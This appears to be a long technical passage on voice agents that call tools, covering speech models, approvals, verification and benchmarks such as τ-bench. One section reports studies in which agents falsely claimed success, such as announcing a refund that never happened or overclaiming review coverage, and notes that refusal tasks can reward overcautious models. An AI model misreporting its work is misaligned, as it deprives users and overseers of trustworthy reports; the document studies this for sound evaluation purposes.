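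A speech-to-speech model can use tone of voice and overlapping speech, which a transcript loses, but it gives a developer less to inspect. Moshi's inner monologue covers only the words Moshi itself speaks, so it doesn't show how the model interpreted the other speaker. GPT-Live supplies a transcript of the other speaker, but it arrives separately, so the log of a phone call could read "Friday" even though the model had acted on "Thursday".

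### Where the tool calls go

Moshi's three streams leave no obvious place for a tool call. Writing JSON in the text stream would disrupt the speech that the stream guides. *DuplexSLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate action stream for plans and tool calls. Its model works in chunks of 160 milliseconds. In each chunk, it takes in two pieces of the user's audio, produces one text token and four audio tokens for its own speech, and can write up to ten tokens in the action stream. A tool call of 30 tokens takes three chunks, or about half a second, and the model can keep talking throughout. Each tool call has a time stamp, so a developer can see what the user had said by then.

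Zhang and colleagues tested the model on 900 spoken requests, mostly for functions in cars and smart homes. Its tool calls came an average of 0.64 seconds from the ideal moment, compared with 2.77 seconds for a cascade. The cascade was more accurate, at 91.3% against 85.6%, and its lead was larger on requests that needed several tool calls, at 89.3% against 75.0%. For an errand such as the dentist's appointment, the lower accuracy would probably matter more than the two seconds saved.

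*A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the work between two models. A full-duplex front end holds the conversation. When a request needs a tool, the front end emits a special token, says something like "Let me pull that up" and sends a transcript to a text model. The text model makes the tool calls and returns an answer, which the front end repeats aloud. GPT-Live has a similar design and can keep talking while another model handles the tool call.

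In tests by Hu and colleagues, the front end recognised 92–97% of the requests that needed a tool. People would hear the holding phrase within about 0.8 seconds but wait around three seconds for the substantive reply. The design lets developers replace the text model without retraining the front end, but it again relies on a transcript, which can contain errors. A better speech recogniser raised the average score for tool calls from 73.0% to 74.6%. As a side effect of learning to delegate, the front end started speaking during 68% of the pauses in one test, up from 53%.

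### Pauses and murmurs

A receptionist looking through a diary may say "Let me see, Friday…" and then stop for two seconds. If the endpointing software, which detects when a speaker has finished, relies on silence alone, a short limit makes the agent interrupt her and a long one delays every reply. Pipecat waits for 0.2 seconds of silence by default and LiveKit for 0.55, and both then use a small model to predict whether the turn is complete. In 31% of responses to a recorded speaker, LiveKit's model wrongly classified the turn as unfinished, so the agent waited the maximum of 2.5 seconds unnecessarily.

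Listeners also say "mm-hmm" or "ok" to show they are following. Linguists call these sounds backchannels, and people normally keep talking through them. Popoca Moran and colleagues played backchannels while their agents were speaking, in 15 conversations per system. With default settings, the two cascades stopped at almost every one and often took it as an answer. An "ok" spoken over the agent led it to record an agreement on the price in three of Pipecat's conversations and two of LiveKit's, but in none of GPT-Live's. The numbers are small, but the mistake is serious because if the receptionist murmured "ok" just to show she was listening while the agent asked the clinic about Thursday evening, the agent might move the calendar entry to a time nobody had offered.

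Requiring a longer or louder interruption would prevent some of these mistakes, but then the agent might also ignore a quick "no". Telling real interruptions from other sounds takes some understanding of what the person said. Xu and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguishes pauses, backchannels, interruptions and continuations with about 96% accuracy on its own test set. DuplexSLA builds this kind of classification into the speech model. It stopped correctly for 99% of real interruptions, compared with 64–79% for the commercial models tested, though Zhang and colleagues designed both DuplexSLA and the test.

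### Corrections after a tool call has begun

Stopping the agent's speech doesn't cancel a tool call that it has already made. Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish the endpoint, when the speaker seems to have finished, from commitment, when the agent stores its provisional reading of the request as a fact or acts on it. A correction before commitment changes only the agent's plans, while a later one may require the agent to undo what it has stored or done.

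In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, published in April 2026, Lin, Chen and colleagues tested how agents cope with hesitant speech and changes of mind. They used 100 recordings, made on everyday microphones, of 12 people asking for help with travel, money, housing or online shopping. The recordings include pauses, false starts and corrections. The tools were simulations that returned results instantly. To complete a task, an agent had to call exactly the right tools with every argument correct. The paper tested six configurations, of which five were speech-to-speech models and one was a cascade of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser, GPT-4o and a synthesiser.

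| System | Tasks completed | Completed when the speaker corrected something | Mean time to the answer | Responded | Interrupted the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 59% | 6.89 s | 96% | 13.5% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 35% | 4.25 s | 78% | 19.2% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 47% | 7.26 s | 92% | 14.1% |
| Cascade | 45% | 18% | 10.12 s | 100% | 33.0% |
| Grok | 43% | 29% | 6.65 s | 94% | 25.5% |
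| Ultravox | 41% | 35% | 8.40 s | 96% | 47.9% |

The times are longer than those in the freight test, partly because many tasks needed several tool calls and timing stopped only when the agent gave the requested information. Only about 20 recordings contained a correction, so one recording changes a score in the third column by about five points.

In one recording, the speaker changed a flight's destination from Rome to Milan and its date from 1 June to 3 June. Gemini Live 3.1 searched for flights to Rome more than two seconds before the speaker had finished. The cascade also searched for Rome, because Whisper had finalised the first part of the request before the correction came. GPT-Realtime waited and got both details right. But starting early made Gemini faster on a request with no corrections: it finished three tool calls in 3.9 seconds, while GPT-Realtime took 9.2.

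How early an agent should act depends on how easily someone can undo the action. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) describes a voice agent that starts tools before speech recognition has finished. This suits look-ups such as `list_events`. For `move_event` or a booking, the harness can hold the tool call until the speaker has finished.

Agents also fail for reasons other than timing. Hu and colleagues later ran the test on Gemini 3.5 Flash, which couldn't act too early because it received each recording as a complete turn, and it completed 65% of the tasks. The test consists of single requests, whereas *τ-Voice* (2026) tests full-duplex agents on customer-service tasks that change a database.

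### Misheard names and numbers

A recogniser can get nearly every word right and still make an errand fail by mishearing a key detail. In the freight test, the two cascades got 5–6% of all words wrong but about 13% of the sums of money. GPT-Live's transcripts had errors in 1.5% of words and 2.9% of sums. One person recorded all the lines, so the exact rates may not apply to other voices. In the dental errand, the agent could similarly mishear a day, time or surname, and it would have to read the details back to catch the mistake.

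Laskar and colleagues measured how much accuracy an agent loses with spoken requests by giving models the same requests as text and as audio. They took 313 requests from Confetti, a test of tool calling in conversations, and had synthetic voices read them aloud. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Written request | Audio directly | Audio through a transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
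| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |

Switching from text to audio lowered scores by 1.8 to 4.8 points. Using a transcript helped Gemini slightly and hurt the other two models, so neither design was consistently better. Laskar and colleagues also examined requests that a model had handled correctly as text but not as audio. The most common error was a wrong argument value, which accounted for 57% of Gemini's failures, 54% of GPT-Realtime's and 40% of Qwen's. Between a quarter and two fifths of the failures were wrong decisions about whether to use a tool at all, which better speech recognition alone may not fix.

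Rewriting the requests in vaguer language lowered accuracy more than converting them to audio did. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy fell by 25 points on the vaguer requests, which were still in writing. The synthetic voices also read finished sentences without hesitating. People on the phone are often both vague and hesitant, so the gap of 1.8 to 4.8 points is probably smaller than the one an agent would face in practice.

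Users may also speak their original request to the agent. Chiba, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Talk2Agent* with agents that operate computers. They recorded people reading out the instructions for 351 tasks on a graphical desktop, transcribed the recordings with different speech recognisers and gave the transcripts to the same agent. The agent scored 61.8% with typed instructions and between 55.4% and 59.3% with spoken ones, depending on the recogniser and on whether another model repaired the transcript.

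The choice of recogniser mattered much more for a second set of 60 command-line tasks. Their instructions took nearly two minutes to read aloud and were often full of file names and other exact terms. Chiba and colleagues used synthetic speech for these runs. The agent scored 40.8% both with the original text and with Gemini's transcription of the speech, but only 24.2% with a recogniser called Parakeet. A user would probably never dictate a long file path, so these instructions are harder than most spoken requests.

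The usual measure of speech recognition, the share of words that are wrong, correlated only weakly with the agent's scores (0.22). Chiba and colleagues got a correlation of 0.47 by listing the details that each task's scoring depended on and checking which were correct in the transcript. For a clinic's phone line, this would mean counting errors in names, dates and times separately from other errors.

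### Silence while a tool runs

A person on the phone can't see that an agent is looking something up. After a few seconds of silence, the receptionist may ask whether anyone is there or hang up. A holding phrase helps, but its timing matters. Ultravox used one in 88% of its responses in Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, and usually spoke before it made its first tool call, which delayed the answer. It also tended to start before the speaker had finished. It told the person correcting the flight to Rome that it would update a passport number. An agent does better if it starts the tool first and speaks while the tool runs, without promising anything specific.

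Gemini Live 3.1 had the opposite problem. It produced no speech in 22 of the 100 recordings, but still made tool calls in 86% of those. On the phone to the clinic, such an agent could book the Friday slot in the user's calendar without telling the receptionist.

*MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests the language model inside a cascade separately from the speech recogniser and synthesiser. Seven models handled up to 490 simulated phone calls in seven languages. Each model exchanged text with a simulated caller and simulated tools, and some scenarios included a garbled word or split the caller's sentence into several messages. Six of the models chose the right operation at almost the same rate, earning between 82.3% and 88.7% of the available points, but their overall scores ranged from 49.5 to 73.9. The seventh model scored 33.4.

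The task and the conversation each count for half of the overall score. The six models were within 11 points of one another on the task but 38 points apart on the conversation, so most of the overall spread came from how they talked. GPT-5.2 sent the speech synthesiser no text with 2,672 of its 2,765 tool calls, and it ended 460 of 461 phone calls without saying goodbye. In 43 of its 60 Hindi conversations, Qwen3.8-27B wrote mostly in Latin letters, which a Hindi synthesiser can't pronounce properly.

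A developer could fix much of this easily, for instance by making the harness play a stock phrase whenever a tool call comes without speech. The differences in task scores would be harder to remove. Among the same six models, scores ranged from 64.9% to 78.1% for correct argument values and from 42.4% to 73.3% for reaching the result the caller wanted. Small differences between models mean little, because language models judged the conversations and parts of the tasks, and Mishra and colleagues haven't yet compared those judgements with blinded human ratings.

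### What the receptionist actually heard

Suppose the agent begins to say, "Great, Friday at half past four, and please ignore the web form asking for Thursday." The receptionist interrupts with "Lovely" after "half past four", and the agent stops talking. The language model has already written the whole sentence, and if all of it stays in the context, the model's next output will be based on a record in which the receptionist heard about the web form and agreed to ignore it. The agent may then say goodbye while the clinic still has the request for Thursday.

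To correct the record, the harness needs the time at which the agent spoke each word. In a cascade, the synthesiser can produce audio faster than the phone line plays it, so the harness has to match the text to the audio it has sent and delete the rest of the text. Speech-to-speech models provide the timing in other ways. Moshi's text stream lines up with its audio, and DuplexSLA is trained to transcribe its own speech in the chunk where each word is spoken. GPT-Live returns a start and end time for every word, but Popoca Moran and colleagues found that these times leave out the delay before the audio reaches the listener. The times also ran faster than the computer's clock, gaining 0.8 seconds in a typical conversation of about two minutes.

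Even with accurate times, the agent can't be certain what the receptionist was replying to when she said "Lovely". In the LiveKit test, the delays in each direction added up to about 0.64 seconds, enough for one or two words at an ordinary speaking speed. By the time the harness registers the interruption, it has sent slightly more than the receptionist had heard when she spoke. If those extra words include a date, a time or the request to ignore the form, the agent should repeat them before it hangs up.

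## From draft to approved and verified action

If an agent writes "Thursday" instead of "Friday" in a message to Joan Perry, she can correct it. If it makes the same mistake in an email to her clinic, the receptionist may act on it before Joan knows anything about it. The sentence is then an argument of a tool call:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "frontdesk@clinic.example",
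    "subject": "Joan Perry's check-up",
    "body": "Thank you for moving my check-up to Thursday at 16:30. Please ignore the request I sent through your website."
  }
}
```

The call is valid, because the schema only requires the body to be text. A free-text box on a form has the same weakness.

### Keeping the text and the booking in agreement

The receptionist has already booked Friday, and the agent has moved the calendar entry to match. The model may have written "Thursday" in the email because its context still contains the web form, which lists Thursday at 16:30 as the preferred time. A receptionist who trusts the email more than the diary might move the appointment again.

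For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use existing agents for tasks such as planning a trip. The most common error was a mismatch between what the agent described and what it did. In one case, the activity log recorded a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

A harness can prevent many of these mismatches by storing each agreed value once, and it can use the slot table from the clinic's form for this. After the phone call, the table gets an entry for the appointment, `2026-12-11T16:30`, with the call as its source. The harness passes this value to `move_event`, and the model writes the email with a placeholder for the date and time. The harness then fills in "Friday 11 December at 16:30", working out the weekday from the date. It can also check the finished email and hold it if it contains a date or time that isn't in the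 table.

The words around the placeholder can still be wrong, for instance if the model thanks the clinic for cancelling the appointment. If the agent misheard the receptionist, the email and the calendar will both show the same wrong day.

### From commitment to report

Storing Friday in the table is what Xu and colleagues call commitment, because later actions now depend on it. They then follow the action through authorisation, execution, observation, verification, recovery and a report to the user. Each step needs its own evidence:

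| Step | In the dental errand | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The agent stores Friday 11 December at 16:30 | The receptionist's complete answer, with the date read back |
| Authorisation | Joan permits the change | Her approval of this time, or of a range that includes it |
| Execution | The harness runs `move_event` | The calendar service's response |
| Observation | The agent looks up the week again | The entry as it now stands |
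| Verification | The agent compares the entry with the request | One check-up, on Friday, after Joan finishes work |
| Recovery | The agent corrects anything that doesn't match | A second lookup after the correction |
| Report | The agent tells Joan the result | The results of the checks |

If "Friday" could mean this week or next, the agent should settle the date before it stores anything.

Authorisation depends on who is asking and what they have approved. Joan's approval of a Thursday appointment doesn't cover a Friday one. Xu and colleagues point out that recognising a person's voice doesn't establish what that person may do. An agent on a shared speaker might correctly recognise Joan's son, but he isn't authorised to move his mother's appointments.

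A model can issue a tool call that never runs, because the harness blocks it or the connection fails. A service can also accept a request and complete only part of it. A response from the mail server shows that the server accepted the email, but not that anybody at the clinic has read it.

Xu and colleagues don't count a component's report of its own success as independent evidence, so the agent should look up the calendar again after changing it. The agent can't look up the clinic's diary, but the receptionist can read the entry back, or the clinic's booking system may send a text message. The text message is stronger evidence because it comes from the system that holds the booking. Even then, the agent may not have met Joan's goal. The calendar and the clinic's diary can both show Friday at 16:30, but Joan can't go if she finishes work at six.

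The agent can easily correct a calendar entry by moving it again. It cannot take back an email or a phone call, so it has to send a correction or call back. Repeating an action that seems to have failed is risky, because the first attempt may have worked and the clinic would then have two bookings.

Xu and colleagues identify three points for containing an error: before the agent sends a tool call, after the result comes back, and before the agent reports success. The agent should request approval before it sends the call, when there is still nothing to undo.

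### Ways of asking for consent

On the phone, the agent can read the details back: "So that's Friday the eleventh at half past four, for Joan Perry?" This takes a few seconds and lets the receptionist correct a misheard date. The agent should wait for a clear answer rather than accept a murmur. Reading the details back doesn't establish whether Joan consents, because she isn't on the line.

Before submitting a web form, the agent can show Joan the completed summary page so that she sees the exact values the clinic will receive. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that previews of changes and outlines of plans give people the most information. Most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw one-line command, and some ask "Allow this action?" with no context.

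Joan can't preview a phone call because nobody knows what the receptionist will offer, but she can approve a plan for it. CALL-E, a calling service for other companies' agents, has the user approve the exact plan before each phone call, according to a press release from its maker, AI Rudder, carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone Calls* (2026). If Joan's plan allows only Thursday at 16:30, the agent has to turn down Friday and phone again later, but if it allows any convenient time, she has approved very little. A better plan would permit any weekday this week from 16:00, let the agent give her name and date of birth but no health information, and tell it to end the call without booking if nothing fits.

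Joan could also give standing permission for low-risk actions, such as looking up her calendar. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested such rules with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions involving email, travel and spending, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action. In another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

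| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Approved an unrequested phone call to the airport, when asked | 88% | 84% | 100% |

The group with rules did worst, but rarely because its rules were too permissive. People set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. Only 15 unrequested actions ran automatically. Setting a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's experiment can't confirm that.

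Some of these approvals were reasonable, since many travellers would welcome a phone call to confirm their flight. The money was also imaginary, which may help explain why 61% of those asked in the third group approved a $25 airport lounge pass. People wrote only ten "allow" rules, so the experiment provides little evidence against standing permission for harmless lookups.

### When a question is worth the interruption

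The earlier rule for unknown slots assumed that the user would know the answer. With an approval prompt, she may miss the mistake. Asking then pays for itself only if

e × d × C > q

where e is the probability that the action is wrong, d is the probability that the user notices when asked, C is the cost of a wrong action and q is the cost of asking. Suppose a question takes Joan half a minute. With invented error rates, and costs in minutes of her time, the saving from each question is:

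| Action | e | C | Saving if she notices 90% of errors | Saving if she notices 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the calendar entry | 2% | 5 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Email the clinic | 3% | 40 | 1.08 | 0.12 |
| Accept a new appointment | 5% | 180 | 8.1 | 0.9 |

If Joan reads carefully, the agent should ask before sending the email and before accepting the appointment, but not before moving the calendar entry. If she approves almost everything, asking about the email takes more time than it saves. The email is still as risky, so the harness needs another way to check it, such as comparing its dates with the slot table.

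The rule doesn't account for the harm of mistakenly refusing a correct action. Otherwise it resembles the one in *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which weighs the value of an answer against the burden of the question. People seem to reason in a similar way. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) found that the decision to ask a clarifying question depends jointly on uncertainty and how bad a wrong action would be. A model based on expected regret fitted people's choices better than versions that left out either factor.

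On a long task, the agent also has to choose when to ask. If each of n steps is correct with probability p, the first error falls at step m with probability pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p). For ten steps at 95%, the chance of at least one error is 40%. A user who checks only at the end may have to search the whole run for it. Zhou and colleagues estimate the time for a stretch of n steps, apart from any work that remains afterwards, as

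T = t_confirm + Σ pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p) · (m · t_diagnose + t_correct + (n − m + 1) · t_redo), summing over m from 1 to n

The terms are the times needed to check the latest result, inspect each step up to the error, explain the correction and redo the steps from there. This simplified form assumes that every step has the same accuracy and timings. The software compares possible checkpoints and picks those with the shortest expected total time.

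In a test of these checkpoints, 48 people supervised simulated agents doing online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took 13.5% less time on average than when people checked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the intermediate checks. The model assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step, but it can't undo a phone call that has already confused the clinic. The agent needs approval before an action like that, even if the next scheduled check comes later.

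### People who approve without reading

The best evidence on inattentive approval comes from programming. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Those approvals could be reasonable, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

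Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and people might be more careful with their own work. A dental errand needs perhaps three approvals, so fatigue from dozens of prompts matters less. But most testers missed the dangerous command even early in a session, and Yan's participants approved 40% of unrequested actions with only 18 decisions to make.

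Many people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of these, and uninformative prompts in 31. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that people give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. Some of this added trust is probably justified.

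For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may approve out of fatigue. The harness shouldn't stop asking Joan for approval just because she has approved ten emails in a row. They also recommend telling people whether an action can be undone, and letting them refuse one action without rejecting the whole approach. Joan might reject Friday but still want the agent to phone the clinic.

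The content of an approval prompt also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

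Hossain and colleagues gave four approval screens to 20 people each. Every person judged six forbidden actions and six legitimate ones.

| Information on the screen | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
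| Same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. After statistical adjustment, the summary lowered approval of forbidden actions by 7.9 percentage points, but this benefit is uncertain because the interval around the estimate runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the forbidden actions.

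The last screen shows the original instruction in the user's own words, the exact action from a trusted record, and a description of the action's combined effect, with links to the events that support the description. For the dental email, it could show Joan's "later in the week, after work" and state that sending the message will confirm Friday 11 December at 16:30 and withdraw the request for Thursday. A link would open the receptionist's words. Reading this might take the half minute assumed above, which is too long for every calendar lookup but reasonable before an email to the clinic.

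This is a reason to ask users less often and to ask better questions. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have stronger opinions about plans, but they evidently read them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* identifies screening by risk as the only approach claimed to combine little fatigue with high security, though it found no commercial product that screens this way. Anthropic's automated check now comes close to doing so. A sensible arrangement for Joan would be for the agent to look things up without asking, get her approval for one plan before the phone call, and ask again only if the clinic's offer falls outside that plan.

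### When an agent says "Done" and it isn't

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 recorded attempts at simulated customer-service tasks by agents from eight model families. In one failure, the agent told the customer that it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database held no record of either. Agents falsely claimed success in 36% of the 1,730 failed attempts, or about 6% of all attempts. The rate among failed attempts ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to justify the claim without checking it.

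False claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom. In telecom, the simulated user could check the state of the system independently. This may be why the share was lower, although Advani had only one set of tasks of this kind and can't rule out other explanations.

Longer jobs can produce far more false reports. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files and explain what they had covered. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. Even by this generous standard, 67.9% of the 1,140 reviews were incomplete. Of the incomplete reviews, 52.8% falsely claimed full coverage and another 27.5% didn't mention the gap, so more than half of all the reviews were misleading.

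Models differed in how they misled the user. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 36 of its 100 reviews but mentioned any gaps in the other 64. Grok-4.6 made only eight such claims but didn't mention gaps in 54 reviews. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had opened every file.

The two studies' results probably differ so much because they tested different kinds of work. An agent can skip files in a long review and still write a convincing report, whereas a customer-service task usually depends on a few changes to a database. Smyth and colleagues also count omissions. An errand like Joan's is closer to customer service, so Advani's 6% is the better guide, though he tested older models.

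A report can also be false when the agent has done most of the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 69.3% of the false claims it studied as overstatements of success. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its code and reported "Done", but its colleagues were waiting for the code on a different branch. In the dental errand, the equivalent would be sending a well-written email to the wrong clinic.

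Asking a second model to read the transcript is a poor check. The best of Advani's model judges found 13% of the false successes when limited to flagging 10% of attempts for human review. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of completion. A simple classifier trained on word patterns found 72% at the same flag rate, but half of its flags were false alarms, and it needed new examples to work well in a different field. Advani recommends using the classifier to choose which cases people review, and checking the actual state of the system when the stakes are high.

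For Joan's errand, the harness can compare each claim in the final message with the record of tool calls. This would catch an agent that reports sending an email without calling `send_email`. A fresh calendar lookup would catch an entry that is still on Tuesday. For the phone call, CALL-E's maker describes a report that gives the agreed result, the lines of conversation that support it and the system's confidence. Joan could use those lines to check that the receptionist offered Friday, but not that the receptionist saved the appointment in the diary.

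The agent's message to Joan should state only what it has checked: "The receptionist confirmed Friday 11 December at 16:30, and I've moved the entry in your calendar. I've emailed the clinic to withdraw the web request for Thursday, but they haven't replied yet."

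## How task success is tested

To measure how often an agent gets errands right, such as moving Joan Perry's appointment to Friday, a developer needs a large set of test tasks and a way to score each attempt. Testers score attempts in four main ways. They can compare the agent's tool calls with the expected ones, inspect the database or application afterwards, have another language model read the record of the attempt, or ask people whether they would accept the finished work.

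### Matching the expected call

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is the standard example of call matching. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes one type of question, in which the request needs several calls to the same function, such as a weather lookup for several cities. If the cities were Leeds and York, the expected answer might be:

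```python
get_weather(city="Leeds")
get_weather(city="York")
```

In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe software that turns a model's answer into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the name of each function from its arguments. The software then compares this tree with the expected one, ignoring extra spaces but detecting a missing argument, such as the city in a weather request. The method is quick and inexpensive to run, and it doesn't require a working weather service. By 2025 the best models excelled at single requests of this kind but still had trouble with memory and long tasks.

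A call may match the expected one and still not be useful. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) used a set-up in which BFCL's functions return their own arguments, so the test measures only how accurately a model writes arguments. A model could do well on it and still fail to pass `evt_204` from a calendar lookup to the next call. A good answer can also fail to match, for instance if an agent deletes Joan's appointment and creates a new one on Friday instead of calling `move_event`.

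For conversations with several turns, BFCL also runs a simulated application, such as a file system. According to *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), the scoring software checks the application's state and the model's response after every turn, and the model must pass every check. In another category, the right answer is to make no tool call, so a model that produces nothing can score well. Liu and Han found that the multi-turn test gives a model no credit for asking about a missing detail.

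In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts read the full records of 200 BFCL attempts by one model and disagreed with 20% of the official verdicts. Some attempts had failed because of punctuation, or because of a part of the simulated application unrelated to the request. *Forethought* (2026) reports similar faults, including marking attempts as failures when they reached the right state by a different route.

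### One τ-bench task from start to finish

A final-state check tests only the result of an agent's work, not the steps it took. The best-known example is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A second language model plays the customer, so the agent has to ask questions to find out what the customer wants.

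In one of the shop tasks, the customer is Mei Davis. The task has five parts:

| Part | Contents | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Policy document | Rules for the shop. For example, a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once | The agent |
| Tools | 15 functions, seven of which change the database | The agent |
| Database | 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders | The agent, but only through the tools |
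| Hidden goal | Mei wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts | The simulated user |
| Reference answer | One call that returns the bottle, and the amounts 54.04 and 41.64 | The scoring software |

The simulated user also has instructions about manner. Mei is in debt, sad and very brief. A successful conversation might go like this:

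1. Mei says she wants to return the bottle and exchange the other two items.
2. The agent asks who she is, finds her account and looks up the order. The bottle cost $54.04.
3. The agent looks up the other versions of the bed and the chair, and works out that exchanging both would save $41.64.
4. Because the policy allows only one return or exchange, the agent tells Mei that she has to choose, and gives her both amounts.
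5. Mei chooses the return, as her instructions require.
6. The agent lists the details and asks her to confirm. When she does, it calls `return_delivered_order_items` with the order number, the bottle's identifier and her credit card.
7. The simulated user outputs a marker that ends the conversation.

The scoring software then computes

r = r_action × r_output

The first term is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the reference call would produce, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages to Mei contain both "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that returns the bottle but never mentions the $41.64 scores 1 × 0 = 0.

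The agent can word its messages in any way and look up anything, because neither affects the database. But the comparison works only if each task has exactly one correct final state. If Mei's instructions didn't specify which option she prefers, the simulated user might choose the return in one run and the exchange in the next, and the software would mark one of them wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each shop task more than 40 times with an early agent and checked the tasks it rarely or never passed for ambiguities.

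τ-bench (2024) reported that GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of the test's shop tasks and 35% of its airline tasks. The paper also introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task.

### What the final database leaves out

An agent that returned Mei's bottle without asking her to confirm would pass, even though the shop's policy requires confirmation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a pass may be necessary for a good conversation but is not sufficient.

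An agent can also fail a test after doing the task correctly. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* describes an airline task in which the agent must report a saving of $23,553. An agent that gives the exact figure, $23,552.50, fails because the software searches its messages for the string "23553". Vaghasiya and colleagues found a worse case, in which the reference answer itself was wrong. A customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked for the total cost of her other flights. The agent correctly answered $708, but the reference answer was $1,628, which included the flights she had just asked to cancel.

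Tasks that should end in a refusal have the opposite problem. In one of them, a customer asks to cancel a cheap ticket that can't be cancelled under the airline's policy. The database should stay as it is, so an agent that refuses every request passes, as does one that explains the rule and refuses. OpenRouter points out that such tasks inflate the scores of overcautious models. They still catch some mistakes. GPT-4o mini refused the cancellation in one run, but in another it cancelled the ticket and promised a $208 refund.

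Most of these faults come from the people who write the tasks, not from final-state checks. The *Benchmark* page of Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists known faults in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, such as wrong reference answers and contradictory policies. The best accuracy on all 50 tasks is 58.8%. With the faulty tasks removed, at least one agent reaches 83.1%, according to the leaderboard's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Part of the difference may be because the faulty tasks were also harder, but a test with known faults in nearly half its tasks can't support fine comparisons between models.

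A final-state check also doesn't measure waste. On OpenRouter's version of the airline test, GPT-5.1 passes 80.0% of tasks at an average cost of $0.39, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash passes 77.9% at $0.015. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) measures efficiency directly. For each of 191 long tasks, people mapped the evidence an agent might legitimately need, and software identifies which of the agent's tool calls helped obtain it.

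### What τ²-bench changed

In τ-bench, the customer can only talk, but people who call technical support also have to do things, such as restarting a phone. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom company whose customers can also use tools.

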